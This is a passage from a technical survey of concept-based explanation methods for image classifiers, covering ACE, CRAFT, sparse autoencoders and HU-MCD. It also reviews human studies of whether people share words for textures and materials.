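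Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the method's heatmaps with the labelled regions in Broden, using the best of four candidate maps for each word. For materials, the heatmap counted as a hit in 25.5% of cases, against 19.8% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that links words to single units. For colours it did worse, at 11.4% against 27.0%. There are no figures for texture, because Broden has no outlines for it. They also warn that too large a list of concepts adds noise from irrelevant words.

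### Generated example images

Longer word lists can also be combined with older methods such as TCAV. To run TCAV for "corrugated", an analyst could have an image generator make the example pictures. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, tested whether such pictures can replace photographs.

They used 41 concepts with 3,860 real images: 13 textures from DTD, all ten FMD materials, ten concepts from ImageNet and eight from web searches. Three generators (Flux 1.1, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5) each made 200 pictures per concept. For textures and materials, the prompt asked for a realistic close-up in which the concept fills or dominates the frame. They then computed one concept vector from the real images and one from the generated images, in two layers of each of four ImageNet networks, and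 measured the cosine similarity between the two.

The average similarity was 0.54 for Flux, 0.54 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. The supplement to *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* gives the results for each concept, which vary widely:

| Concept | Source of real images | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
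| Waffled | DTD | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Honeycombed | DTD | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Cracked | DTD | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Striped | DTD | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Chequered | DTD | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Wood | FMD | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Stone | FMD | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Glass | FMD | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Plastic | FMD | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Cast iron | Web search | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Fin | Web search | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

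Regular patterns with one typical look, such as "waffled", do best. All three generators fail on "fin" and "cast iron", and the result for "chequered" depends almost entirely on the generator. The published figures average 0.50 to 0.54 for the ten materials and 0.53 to 0.62 for the 13 textures, depending on the generator.

A low similarity doesn't prove that the generated pictures are wrong. Half of FMD's photographs are regular views of whole objects, while the prompt specified close-ups, so the two sets may show different aspects of the same concept. Even two sets of real photographs would not have a similarity of exactly 1.

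But there is also evidence that the generated pictures are too uniform. The average CLIP similarity between pictures of the same concept was 0.74 for real images and between 0.86 and 0.91 for generated ones. This uniformity matters especially for materials, because FMD's photographs are deliberately varied.

The differences also affect the explanations. With real photographs of spotted things, Visual-TCAV attributed an average of 0.171 of the "dalmatian" score to "spotted". With generated pictures, the average was 0.032, 0.027 or 0.018, depending on the generator. For "striped" and "zebra", the average fell from 0.195 to between 0.033 and 0.111. An analyst who used only generated pictures could conclude that spots contribute little to the "dalmatian" score. Results differed greatly between networks, but the averages were lower with all three generators.

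When no photographs are available for a word, generated pictures seem acceptable for a first look, preferably from more than one generator. A low attribution based on these pictures would be a poor reason to rule the word out.

### Random words do nearly as well

Roth and colleagues studied an earlier method that also uses words from a language model. It adds GPT-3 descriptions to each class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and scores the class by averaging CLIP's similarity between the picture and each description. This improved accuracy and appeared to make the classification interpretable, since each description had its own score.

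They replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", and random strings of characters. Average accuracy on eight image datasets was 57.34% with class names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random ones. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging over many versions of the prompt. Accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching description for each class, which should have helped if CLIP used their meaning.

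On DTD, the figures were 43.18%, 43.99% and 43.16%, so real descriptions helped slightly and random ones didn't. The gain was less than one percentage point, which is small for a method that draws on a language model's knowledge of textures.

The result doesn't apply directly to TextCAM and TEXTER, because they don't use descriptions to classify anything. They also choose explanations by comparing short phrases without the class name, which makes it less likely that the name alone produces a high score. Still, the result shows that a sensible-looking description can score highly for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

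The same control would be easy to add to an explanation method. Zhao and colleagues could add several hundred nonsense phrases to TextCAM's list and count how often one reaches the top five, much as TCAV's users test a concept against random pictures.

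## Finding the network's own features first and naming them afterwards

The methods so far all start from a list of words, written by a person or a language model, and the list can contain only what its author thought of. But training rewards an image classifier for using any property that separates the classes, including those nobody would think to list. Researchers who hold the fourth view therefore look for recurring patterns in the network's activations before asking which of them have names.

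In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) give an example that supports finding features before naming them. They extracted features for the class "basketball" from Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet, and the most important one was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training pictures they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. An analyst who started from words would probably have tried "ball", "orange" and "hoop", and the scores for those words would not have revealed that jerseys mattered. A large residual would have shown that the words missed something, but it would not have identified the jerseys.

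### Clustering pieces of pictures

The method of Ghorbani and colleagues, ACE, explains one class at a time:

1. Take 50 pictures of the class and cut each into segments three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The coarse cut tends to give whole objects, and the finer ones give parts and patches of texture or colour.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, fill the space around it with grey, and record the activations in a late layer.
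3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with similar activations. Keep the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few pictures.
4. Use each remaining cluster as the example images for a concept, and compute its TCAV score for the class.

Nobody has to label anything, and the clusters include low-level concepts as well as higher-level ones. Across 100 ImageNet classes, they included blue, asphalt, car windows and human faces. For "police van", the tyre and the police lettering were important, but asphalt was not, although it appears in almost every picture of the class.

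To test whether the clusters meant anything to people, Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe sets of segments in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym of it. For one set, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". That is good agreement for unlabelled clusters, but "person" and "face" would lead to different predictions about a picture of someone seen from behind.

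ACE also found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three differently or the clustering should have merged them, a question that would not have come up for an analyst who started with the word "ocean".

The method has two technical weaknesses. A small segment on a grey background looks unlike anything in the training pictures, so its activations may be misleading. And each segment can belong to only one cluster, so a piece of wall that is both cracked and mossy has to count as one or the other.

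### Splitting activations into parts that add up

CRAFT, the method that found "dirt" and "ski pants" behind the mistaken "shovel" prediction, avoids both problems. Fel and colleagues use square crops instead of irregular segments because modern networks are often trained on crops. They take the crops from all pictures that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because they want to explain the network rather than the labels.

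The activations of the crops form a matrix A with one row per crop. CRAFT looks for two smaller matrices, U and W, that have no negative entries and make the squared differences between the two sides as small as possible:

A ≈ U Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. This is called non-negative matrix factorisation. A layer with three units and four crops of stone walls shows what it yields:

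| Crop | Activations | Amount of part 1 | Amount of part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |

Part 1 is the vector (2, 1, 0) and part 2 is (0, 1, 3). Crop 4 is the sum of the two, whereas clustering would have had to put it in one group. Because none of the numbers are negative, parts can only add to each other, which makes it easy to read a crop as "some of this and some of that". The result doesn't include names, so someone has to look at the crops and see that 1 and 2 both show cracks and 3 shows moss.

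The parts also depend on which pictures are available. With only crops 3 and 4, (2, 2, 3) could itself be a part, and the fit would be just as exact. If every cracked wall in the collection is also mossy, the factorisation gives no reason to prefer "cracked" over "cracked and mossy". Fel and colleagues note that such factorisations are generally not unique.

A part can be present without affecting the prediction. Suppose the last layer's weights for "stone wall" are (1, 3, −1). Crop 4 then scores 2 + 6 − 3 = 5. Part 1 contributes 2 + 3 = 5, and part 2, the moss, contributes 3 − 3 = 0, so the moss doesn't change the score.

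When the later layers aren't linear, such sums don't work. CRAFT instead multiplies the amount of each concept by a random factor between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs them through the rest of the network many times. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = (average variance of the score when only factor i changes) / (variance of the score when all factors change).

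In the example, the index is 1 for part 1 and 0 for part 2. But a variance has no sign, so a concept that counts strongly against the class also gets a high index.

Some concepts make no sense to people, perhaps because late layers merge several things that belong to the same class. For such a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer to split it into finer concepts. Fel and colleagues tested this by showing people five crops, one of which belonged to a different concept of the same class. Non-experts found the odd one out 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the finer ones. Machine-learning experts found it 70% and 75% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Guessing would give 20%, so most of the concepts are coherent, but far from perfectly.

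### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT's parts belong to one class. A sparse autoencoder can learn features for all classes together, often more features than the layer has units. It turns an activation vector a into a list of feature strengths z, then turns z back into an approximation â of the original:

z = max(0, E a + b), â = D z.

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the vector b. In the common design, it minimises

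|a − â|² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

where the first term punishes errors in the rebuilt activations and the second punishes using many features. Each column of D is one feature's direction, with its length fixed so that the network can't evade the penalty by making z small and D large.

Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild a picture's activations of (3, 4) exactly by using the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, for a total of 7, or the third alone at strength 5. The penalty is lower for the single feature. If many pictures have activations in that direction, the autoencoder has found a recurring pattern that neither unit shows alone.

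The user chooses the number of features and the size of λ, and both affect which features are found. With more features available, one that responds to all ocean surfaces might split into separate features for wavy, calm and shiny surfaces. A small penalty also doesn't guarantee that a person will recognise what a feature responds to.

When TEXTER was used without a sparse autoencoder, the vision transformer seldom gave the generated images the same label as the original photograph. This suggests that the autoencoder's features capture the evidence for a class better than the transformer's individual units do, but it is not evidence that people could name what those features represent.

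### A human study of extracted concepts

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, a method meant to make extracted concepts easier to recognise. It improves on ACE's segments and on an earlier method, MCD, which produces blocky heatmaps.

HU-MCD cuts up the pictures with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines the things in a photograph. It passes each segment through the classifier with a mask and, from the second layer on, ignores activations that come only from outside the segment, so it doesn't need to fill the surroundings with grey. It then groups similar segments and represents each concept by several directions instead of one. The directions that no concept covers form a residual, so the contributions of the concepts and the residual add up exactly to the class score.

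They compared the three methods on ten ImageNet classes with a ResNet50. Each of the 41 participants saw 15 test pictures, each with one region highlighted, and had to match the region to concepts from the same class. They were given five concepts, each shown through example segments without a name, and could choose up to three or none. Participants also marked the concepts they recognised and described them in one or two words.

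| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched correctly | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable, with a description no other concept received | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

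The first row matters most, because matching requires people to apply a concept to a new picture. People recognised half of MCD's concepts but did poorly at matching them, because many concepts for the same class looked alike. The study left out people who scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing, and this would raise all three figures slightly.

HU-MCD also found human hands as a feature for the class "tailed frog", though few people would have put "hand" on a list of words for frogs.

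Even with HU-MCD, participants didn't recognise a third of the concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the method's clearer concepts to the Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines that people had drawn or corrected. People are more likely to outline a wheel or a hand than the cracked part of a wall, so a method that only considers the model's segments may miss low-level concepts, such as textures, that the network uses. Human habits therefore still influence what HU-MCD can find, even though it has no word list.

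### Naming the parts in advance

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, bring a word list back into the factorisation. A language model first writes 25 phrases for each class, of two or three words each, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. The method then works as follows:

1. Lay a grid over each picture, usually seven by seven, and draw a small red circle at one position at a time.
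2. Use CLIP to measure how similar each of the marked pictures is to each phrase. This gives a rough map of where in the picture each phrase applies.
3. Put these maps in place of U and keep them fixed. Find only the W that best rebuilds the classifier's activations, so that every part has a phrase attached from the start.
4. For a new picture, keep W fixed and work out how much of each part its activations contain.

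Akash and colleagues applied this to a ResNet34 on 500 ImageNet classes. They measured how well a few top concepts restore the prediction (insertion) and how much removing them damages it (deletion). FACE, a recent method that doesn't name the parts it finds, chooses them partly to preserve the network's output.

| Method | Named parts | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and colleagues | yes | 0.973 | 0.902 |
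| The same, with U learned instead of fixed | no | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE | no | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | no | 0.918 | 0.808 |

Higher is better in both columns. The phrases are more consistent than FACE's parts. "Maple neck" marks the neck of the guitar in picture after picture, while FACE's leading part marks a different region each time. The phrases' deletion score is slightly lower than FACE's on this test. Akash and colleagues explain that FACE can use any direction that matters to the classifier, including ones that people can't interpret.

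The drop to 0.507 is not enough to show, as they also argue, that the language determines which parts the method finds. CRAFT and FACE don't use names either, and they score 0.808 and 0.939, so a method can score well without words. Fixing U to any reasonably smooth set of maps might help. Running the method with 25 nonsense phrases per class would settle this.

The scores also don't test whether the names are right. If someone swapped the phrases "metal strings" and "tuning pegs" after the fit, every insertion and deletion score would stay the same. The evidence for the names is therefore the maps, which Akash and colleagues didn't ask people to judge.

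Unlike ACE, the method can't reveal features that are missing from its list of phrases. Its example phrases for "basketball" include "player dribbling", "player shoes" and "court floor line". If no phrase on the list mentions jerseys, the evidence from jerseys has to be assigned to a phrase with a similar map, perhaps "player dribbling". The explanation would look sensible but hide the role of jerseys, which ACE revealed.

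The results on medical images were mixed. The method had the highest deletion score on photographs of the retina, at 0.954. It again did better than CRAFT and FACE on skin lesions, but scored only 0.418. Phrases such as "skin irregularity" marked the lesion's border and the surrounding skin, and mostly missed the texture and colour inside, which dermatologists rely on. The deletion score on a vision transformer was 0.02, partly because the transformer's output is computed from a separate set of activations that the test leaves untouched. But the maps were also diffuse. The map for "large ears", for example, covered an elephant's whole head. A few phrases about colour, such as "yellow peel" for a banana, did better.

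### When a feature has no good name

Researchers who extract features first can avoid naming them by showing pictures. ACE and CRAFT present each concept as a row of image segments or crops and leave readers to work out what the pictures have in common. This avoids the risk of choosing a wrong word, but two readers may see different things in the same row, and neither can easily pass the explanation on to someone else.

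A program can also suggest a label. Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, collect the 100 pictures or patches that best match a concept vector and use CLIP to find the closest of 20,000 common English words. Patches often work better than whole pictures. In an early layer of one network, whole pictures produced the label "underwater" for one concept and "insects" for another, while patches produced "blue" and "verde" (Spanish and Italian for "green").

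They first tested the method on concept vectors that each represented a known class. Nine out of ten everyday classes got a suitable word, such as "aircraft" for airplanes and "sailing" for ships, but the vector for frogs got "mating". On handwritten digits, the best match for "one" was "makefile", a programming term.

Features without a known meaning were harder to name. One that responded to something like white was labelled "inbox" and "incorporate", which Schmalwasser and colleagues blame on the limits of CLIP. The method always returns a word, even when none fits, just as the search for the closest material labelled a dalmatian "plastic". Having 20,000 words to choose from didn't prevent the mistake. A label like "inbox" is easy to reject, but "mating" for frogs is more dangerous because people could mistake it for a discovery.

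Researchers can also make precise claims about features without naming them. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) define a concept as whatever a single unit responds to, and deliberately don't require that people can interpret it. They then look for a set of units that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any unit were removed.

Suppose a network's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by 3a + b − c, where a, b and c are the activations of three units, each between 0 and 1. For a picture with a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, "cat" leads by 3. If a stays at 0.9 while b and c vary, the lead is smallest when b = 0 and c = 1, where it is still 1.7. The first unit's activation is therefore enough to guarantee that "cat" scores higher than "dog".

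The guarantee holds only if a linear layer follows and the activations have known limits, and common networks don't meet these conditions without modification. The set the search finds can also depend on the order in which it drops units. Hoarau and colleagues present the result as a heatmap of the chosen units. The heatmap shows which region was sufficient but not which of its properties made it so, so the original problem with heatmaps remains.

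### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining a new word when no existing one fits. They assume that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently. Even where a machine's concept seems to match a human one, they expect a careful look to reveal differences.

Their best evidence that such concepts exist comes from chess. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles. The grandmasters had no words for the concepts beforehand but could learn them.

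Hewitt and colleagues favor using a word because it is short and combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They add that only words at a useful level of detail stay in use, because people rarely need one that is too specific and learn little from one that is too general. A new word also makes wishful interpretation less likely. When researchers called a unit in a language model the "sentiment neuron", the name implied that it tracked what people mean by sentiment. With an invented name, it would have been clearer that they still had to find out what the unit tracked.

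This last reason applies to image classifiers. The name "ski pants" for CRAFT's component suggests that the network has learned about a kind of clothing, when it may only have learned about bulky folds of pale fabric. A made-up name wouldn't suggest either conclusion.

Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that existing words are enough by saying that a long description may be possible for any concept, but would be too cumbersome to use. This is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in their title. They say there that we can't understand AI with existing words, and this argument shows only that doing so would be inconvenient.

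Their demonstrations use a language model, Gemma, rather than an image classifier. They added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it. One such word made Gemma follow instructions about length more often, and another made its repeated answers more varied. Those two words conveyed human ideas to the model, while a third stood for the answers that Gemma itself rates highly. With this third word in place of "good", requests for "extremely good" answers produced results that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good".

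Much of this doesn't apply to a network like VGG16, which takes pixels as input and can't be prompted with words. A new word for one of its features would only help people talk to each other about the network.

A related difficulty is that a word can work well for a model but be uninformative to people. In a follow-up post, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Gemma learned a new word for one-sentence answers and then gave "lack" as a synonym. Although the synonym seemed mistaken, Gemma replied in the same terse way when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", and more tersely than when they asked for a single sentence.

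### Whether people can learn a new word for a feature

A new word is useful only if people can learn to apply it. Hewitt and colleagues agree that a concept must be within the learner's reach. But in their experiments the model, rather than people, learned the new words, and chess champions are unusually good at learning about chess.

The matching task in the HU-MCD study comes close to testing whether people can learn image features they have no words for. Participants saw examples of an unnamed concept and had to recognise it in a new picture. They succeeded 70% of the time with HU-MCD and 31% with MCD, so whether people can learn a feature depends heavily on how researchers extracted it. However, participants could also describe most of HU-MCD's concepts in one or two ordinary words. Their accuracy on the concepts they couldn't describe would be a more direct test, but Grobrügge and colleagues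 don't report it separately.

In a more demanding test by Fel and colleagues, participants studied a network's decisions together with an explanation, then predicted its decisions on new pictures. The scores below are their accuracy divided by that of people who had no explanation, so 1 means no benefit.

| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
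| Kinds of leaf | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Unnamed concepts helped a great deal on huskies and wolves. The leaves are a better test of learning something new, because most people have no words for the differences between them. CRAFT helped on the leaves, but hardly more than a heatmap did. People who saw the concepts did worse on the foxes than people who saw no explanation.

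These results show that people can use features they have no words for, but they don't show that coining a word adds anything to a row of pictures. To test that, researchers could choose features that people match reliably but can't describe, and use the same crops to teach them to two groups. One group would get an invented name for each feature, and the other the best available description in ordinary words. Both would then sort new crops and predict the network's decisions. The researchers could also include some random directions in the layer, since people may learn to apply a name to almost any set of pictures.

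## Whether people have shared words for the missing textures and materials

Researchers who want to invent new words believe that ordinary language can't express what a network has learned. Others add existing words to the list, assuming that a suitable one exists. Which approach is right depends on whether the word is missing from the language or only from the list.

There are three possible reasons why no texture or material word on the list fits an object. The list may lack an ordinary word that everyone knows (a missing entry). The object may have several different surfaces, so no single word suits all of it (a mixed object). Or people may see that certain surfaces belong together but have no shared word for them (an unshared name).

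The dalmatian whose material was labelled "plastic" is a case where the word list lacked the right word, "fur". People use that word every day, and Hiramatsu (2015) cites fur and leather as examples of material categories that refer to the surface of an animal. The streetcar whose texture was labelled "porous" has parts with different textures, and each may have a suitable word. So neither of Gu and Tresp's failures is evidence that people lack shared words for textures or materials. That evidence has to come from experiments on how people name surfaces.

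### Longer lists of materials

*Material Recognition in the Wild with the Materials in Context Database* (Bell, Upchurch and colleagues, 2014) presents MINC, a database of about three million labelled image patches in 23 categories. MINC keeps all ten of FMD's names and adds brick, carpet, ceramic, food, hair, mirror, painted, polished stone, skin, sky, tile, wallpaper and "other".

MINC's material categories include "hair" but not "fur". A dog's coat is hair, so "Dalmatian, material: hair" would be a much better explanation than "plastic". In practice, the method might still not give that explanation. MINC's photographs are everyday scenes from Flickr and pictures from an interior design website, so most of the hair in them is probably human, and a concept vector built from it may not match a short-haired dog very closely.

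MINC grew out of OpenSurfaces, which supplied Network Dissection's material labels. Bell and colleagues combined various smaller categories into "other", so if OpenSurfaces had a separate label for fur, it must have gone into "other" or "hair". The strawberry at least has an accurate label, "food", but that label gives little information about how a surface looks.

FMD leaves out many ordinary material words. For *Core dimensions of human material perception*, Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025) started from about 40,000 American English words and two-word expressions. They kept the roughly 8,670 nouns that people rate as concrete, then picked out those that name a material one can photograph. This left 200 words, including algae, brass, feather, fleece, rubber and straw. Of the 200 words, 106 fall outside all ten FMD categories. The list is still incomplete, and they left out food because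 they found it hard to say whether celery or soup is a material.

All of these are missing from the list, and adding them solves the problem only if people can apply the new words to photographs, which they often can't. Many of the online workers who labelled OpenSurfaces couldn't tell stone from concrete, granite from marble, or clear plastic from opaque plastic. Bell and colleagues merged each of these pairs because many of the labels would otherwise have been wrong. An explanation that uses the word "granite" may be correct, but a reader who can't tell granite from marble can't check it against the picture.

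More words don't help with an object made of several materials, because the explanation has room for only one word. Sharan and colleagues mention that cars tend to be made of metal and glass, and both names are already on their list of ten. Labelling places within a picture, instead of the whole picture, does help. Each MINC label names the material at the centre of a patch. Bell and colleagues trained a network on these labels, and it reached 85.2% accuracy on patches, averaged over the categories, and 73.1% when they extended it to label every pixel of a photograph. An explanation for the streetcar could then use "metal" for one place and "glass" for another. The same would work for textures if the method keeps track of positions, as Visual-TCAV does.

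(MINC might not call the side of a streetcar metal. Its second-largest category is "painted", with 465,076 patches, and a painted metal panel fits both names.)

### Grouping texture words

For textures, the most relevant early evidence is Bhushan, Rao and Lohse's 1997 study *The Texture Lexicon*, whose 98 adjectives became the starting point for DTD. In its first experiment, participants grouped the adjectives by similarity without seeing any pictures, as Matthews, Nixon and Niranjan explain in *Enriching Texture Analysis with Semantic Data*.

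The words fell into eleven main groups. One contains "knitted", "meshed" and "woven", another "cracked", "crinkled" and "wrinkled", and another "dotted", "speckled" and "spotted". Three dimensions account for 82% of the variation in how people grouped the words. They run from repetitive to non-repetitive, from straight to circular, and from simple to complex.

The second experiment measured how strongly texture words go with texture pictures, using Pearson's contingency coefficient:

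C = √(χ² / (χ² + N)),

where N is the number of observations and χ² measures how far the counts of word and picture pairings depart from what unrelated choices would produce. C is 0 when words and pictures are unrelated, and it always stays below 1. It was 0.63 when people matched words to given pictures and 0.56 when they matched pictures to given words. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that the categories of texture words and those of texture pictures are strongly tied.

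The 1997 study's result is encouraging for a list of texture words, but it concerns groups of words. If one person calls a dalmatian "spotted" and another calls it "speckled", they agree at that level because both words belong to the same group. "Bumpy" and "pitted" also belong to one group. An explanation has to use a particular word, and the study doesn't show that people would choose the same one.

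The pictures may also vary in ways that the words don't. In *Development of the NBT-53 Texture Library for the Study of Texture Semantics*, Chinni, Colón and colleagues (2025) asked 59 people to judge which textures looked alike. Three dimensions again described the answers, and other participants named them fine to coarse, hard to soft, and random to non-random. Only the last clearly matches a dimension from the word study. This is weak evidence because the two studies used different materials and methods, but it suggests that sorting words isn't a reliable substitute for sorting surfaces.

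### Grouping surfaces and then naming them

Brown and Lindsey's (2024) conference abstract, *Categorization and naming of surface texture and color*, describes a study in which sixteen people sorted 99 physical samples by appearance into as many groups as they liked, then gave a single term for what the samples in each group had in common. Each sample had one of nine colours or several at once, and the surfaces included smooth, ridged, nubbly, metallic, burlap, felt and glitter.

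Nobody told them what to sort by. Eleven people sorted by texture, four by colour, and one by both.

| | Sorted by colour | Sorted by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 11 |
| Groups per person | 9–10 | 11–16 |
| Agreement on the groups | 90% | 95% |
| Different terms used | 14 | 100 |
| Samples for which two people gave the same term | 87.4% | 11.7% |

The best evidence that people lack shared names for textures is that they agreed about which surfaces belong together at least as well as they agreed about colours, but named the textures slowly and with difficulty, and seldom used the same terms. Some people used "shiny" or "woven" for several different textures.

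The sample is very small. The colour figure comes from only four people, who make six pairs, and those four had chosen to sort by colour, perhaps because colour words come easily to them. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable. But each has a standard error of about three percentage points, and they differ by 76 points, so a larger study would probably find a large gap too.

The gap is harder to interpret. If "bumpy" and "nubbly" counted as two terms, as seems likely, some of the disagreement is between near-synonyms, and a comparison of groups like the one in 1997 would have found more agreement. Participants also had to use a single term, so they couldn't answer "rough woven cloth". Brown and Lindsey described their own samples without trouble, partly with names of materials such as "felt", "burlap" and "vinyl upholstery". At least some of these surfaces therefore have a good word,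 but it names a material instead of a texture, and not everyone thinks of it.

### Understanding a word that someone else supplies

Finding a word is also harder than understanding one, and the reader of an explanation only needs to know which surfaces "nubbly" describes, not come up with the word.

People do well at choosing from names they already have, at least for common materials. The 84.9% accuracy on FMD, mentioned earlier, comes from this kind of task, since every picture belongs to one of ten known categories. But people may identify a material partly by recognising the object, as when they call something leather because it is a handbag. Sharan and colleagues compared people with a computer program on altered versions of the photographs. The program did about as well as people when the photographs kept mainly colour, texture and local shape, but far worse when they kept mainly the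 object's outline and identity.

Materials also seem harder to name than objects. Wiebel, Valsecchi and Gegenfurtner (2013) found in *The speed and accuracy of material recognition in natural images* that, at longer viewing times, people sorted materials less accurately than objects. Colour helped considerably, which makes the failure of Gu and Tresp's colour vectors more of a problem.

The most direct comparison of seeing with being told comes from Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020). In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, they took groups of ImageNet pictures that two networks, SeLa and MoCo, had formed without any labels. They then ran two versions of the same test:

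1. For learnability, a participant sees ten pictures from a group, then two new pictures, and picks the one that belongs to the group.
2. For describability, the participant reads a short description of the group instead of seeing the ten pictures.

Guessing gives 50% in both. Each group had one description written by a person and another produced by a program. The program captioned every picture and chose the caption most typical of the group and least typical of the other groups. 25,829 people took part.

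Laina and colleagues also measured how well each group matches an existing ImageNet class:

purity = 1 − H / log 1000,

where H is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the group, which is large when the labels are spread over many classes. A purity of 1 means that all the pictures have the same label. Low-purity groups are the interesting ones here, because no class name fits them.

| Network and purity | Ten example pictures | Description by a person | Description by a program |
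|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 84.2% | 78.7% |
| SeLa, 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| MoCo, 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| MoCo, 0.5–0.6 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 92.7% |

At a purity of 0.5 to 0.6, people learned the groups almost perfectly, and a short description worked nearly as well as the pictures. These groups are missing entries in the ImageNet class list, because no class matched them but a phrase for them was easy to find.

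For MoCo's least pure groups, the problem looks more like a shortage of words. People who saw examples were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for those who read a person's description. Each figure is based on 600 answers, so the difference is too large to be chance. But people who read the program's descriptions were right 83.7% of the time, so part of the shortfall came from how the person described the groups and not from the language. For SeLa, descriptions beat examples. Laina and colleagues explain that a phrase like "low quality photo" can convey a group better than a few pictures can.

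These results weaken the claim that language falls short, but they don't refute it. The wrong picture came from anywhere in the collection, so a rough description was usually enough to tell the pictures apart. When Laina and colleagues took the wrong picture from the most similar group instead, people who had seen ten examples were right only 55% to 75% of the time. So people don't pick up many of the finer distinctions even from pictures, and no word for them, old or new, would help much. Most of the groups also seem to concern kinds of objects and scenes, which English has plenty of words for, rather than surfaces.

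### What descriptions of materials leave out

In *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024) looked at finer differences between surfaces. They used an image generator to make 72 pictures of soaps, rocks, squishy toys and blends of these, such as something halfway between a soap and a rock. Sixteen people arranged the pictures on a screen so that similar materials were close together, then described each picture in their own words, giving the material's name, colour, optical properties, mechanical properties and surface texture.

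Liao and colleagues used a language model to turn the descriptions into vectors, then compared the distances between those vectors with the distances in the arrangement. Averaged over all participants, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.74. The correlation fell to 0.50 when they left out the names of the materials, so a noun like "soap" or "crystal" conveys a good deal that the rest of the description doesn't.

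Liao and colleagues then tried to match each picture's place in the arrangement to its place among the descriptions, using only the pattern of distances. They correctly matched nine of the 72 pictures (12.5%) using group averages, and one to five using a single person's data. Guessing would match about one. Most errors were between pictures of similar materials, and the blends were the hardest to match. The descriptions thus separated soaps from rocks but left out much of what distinguishes one soap from another. The researchers suggest that people had difficulty describing features such as uneven colour and complicated surface shape accurately and consistently.

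The matching test is severe, however. When the researchers matched the arrangement to image features from OpenCLIP, a vision-language model, only 11 of the 72 pictures matched, even though no one had put those features into words. Some of the loss may also have occurred in the language model, since a richer one gave slightly better matches. People also agreed with each other more in their descriptions than in their arrangements. On average, one person's results correlated with everyone else's at 0.57 for words and 0.41 for vision. This seems to contradict Brown and Lindsey, but the measures differ. A language model gives "bumpy" and "nubbly" similar vectors, while a count of identical terms treats them as different words.

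How agreement is counted matters as much in the study by Schmidt and colleagues. They used 1.87 million judgements of which materials look alike to find 36 dimensions, then asked 20 people to label each one. On average, the three most frequent labels for a dimension made up 81% of the answers, which the researchers call good agreement. But two randomly chosen answers would match only about 22% of the time if those three labels were equally common, and about 66% of the time if a single label accounted for nearly all of the 81%. The researchers also warn that words alone are unlikely to capture all the nuances of the dimensions.

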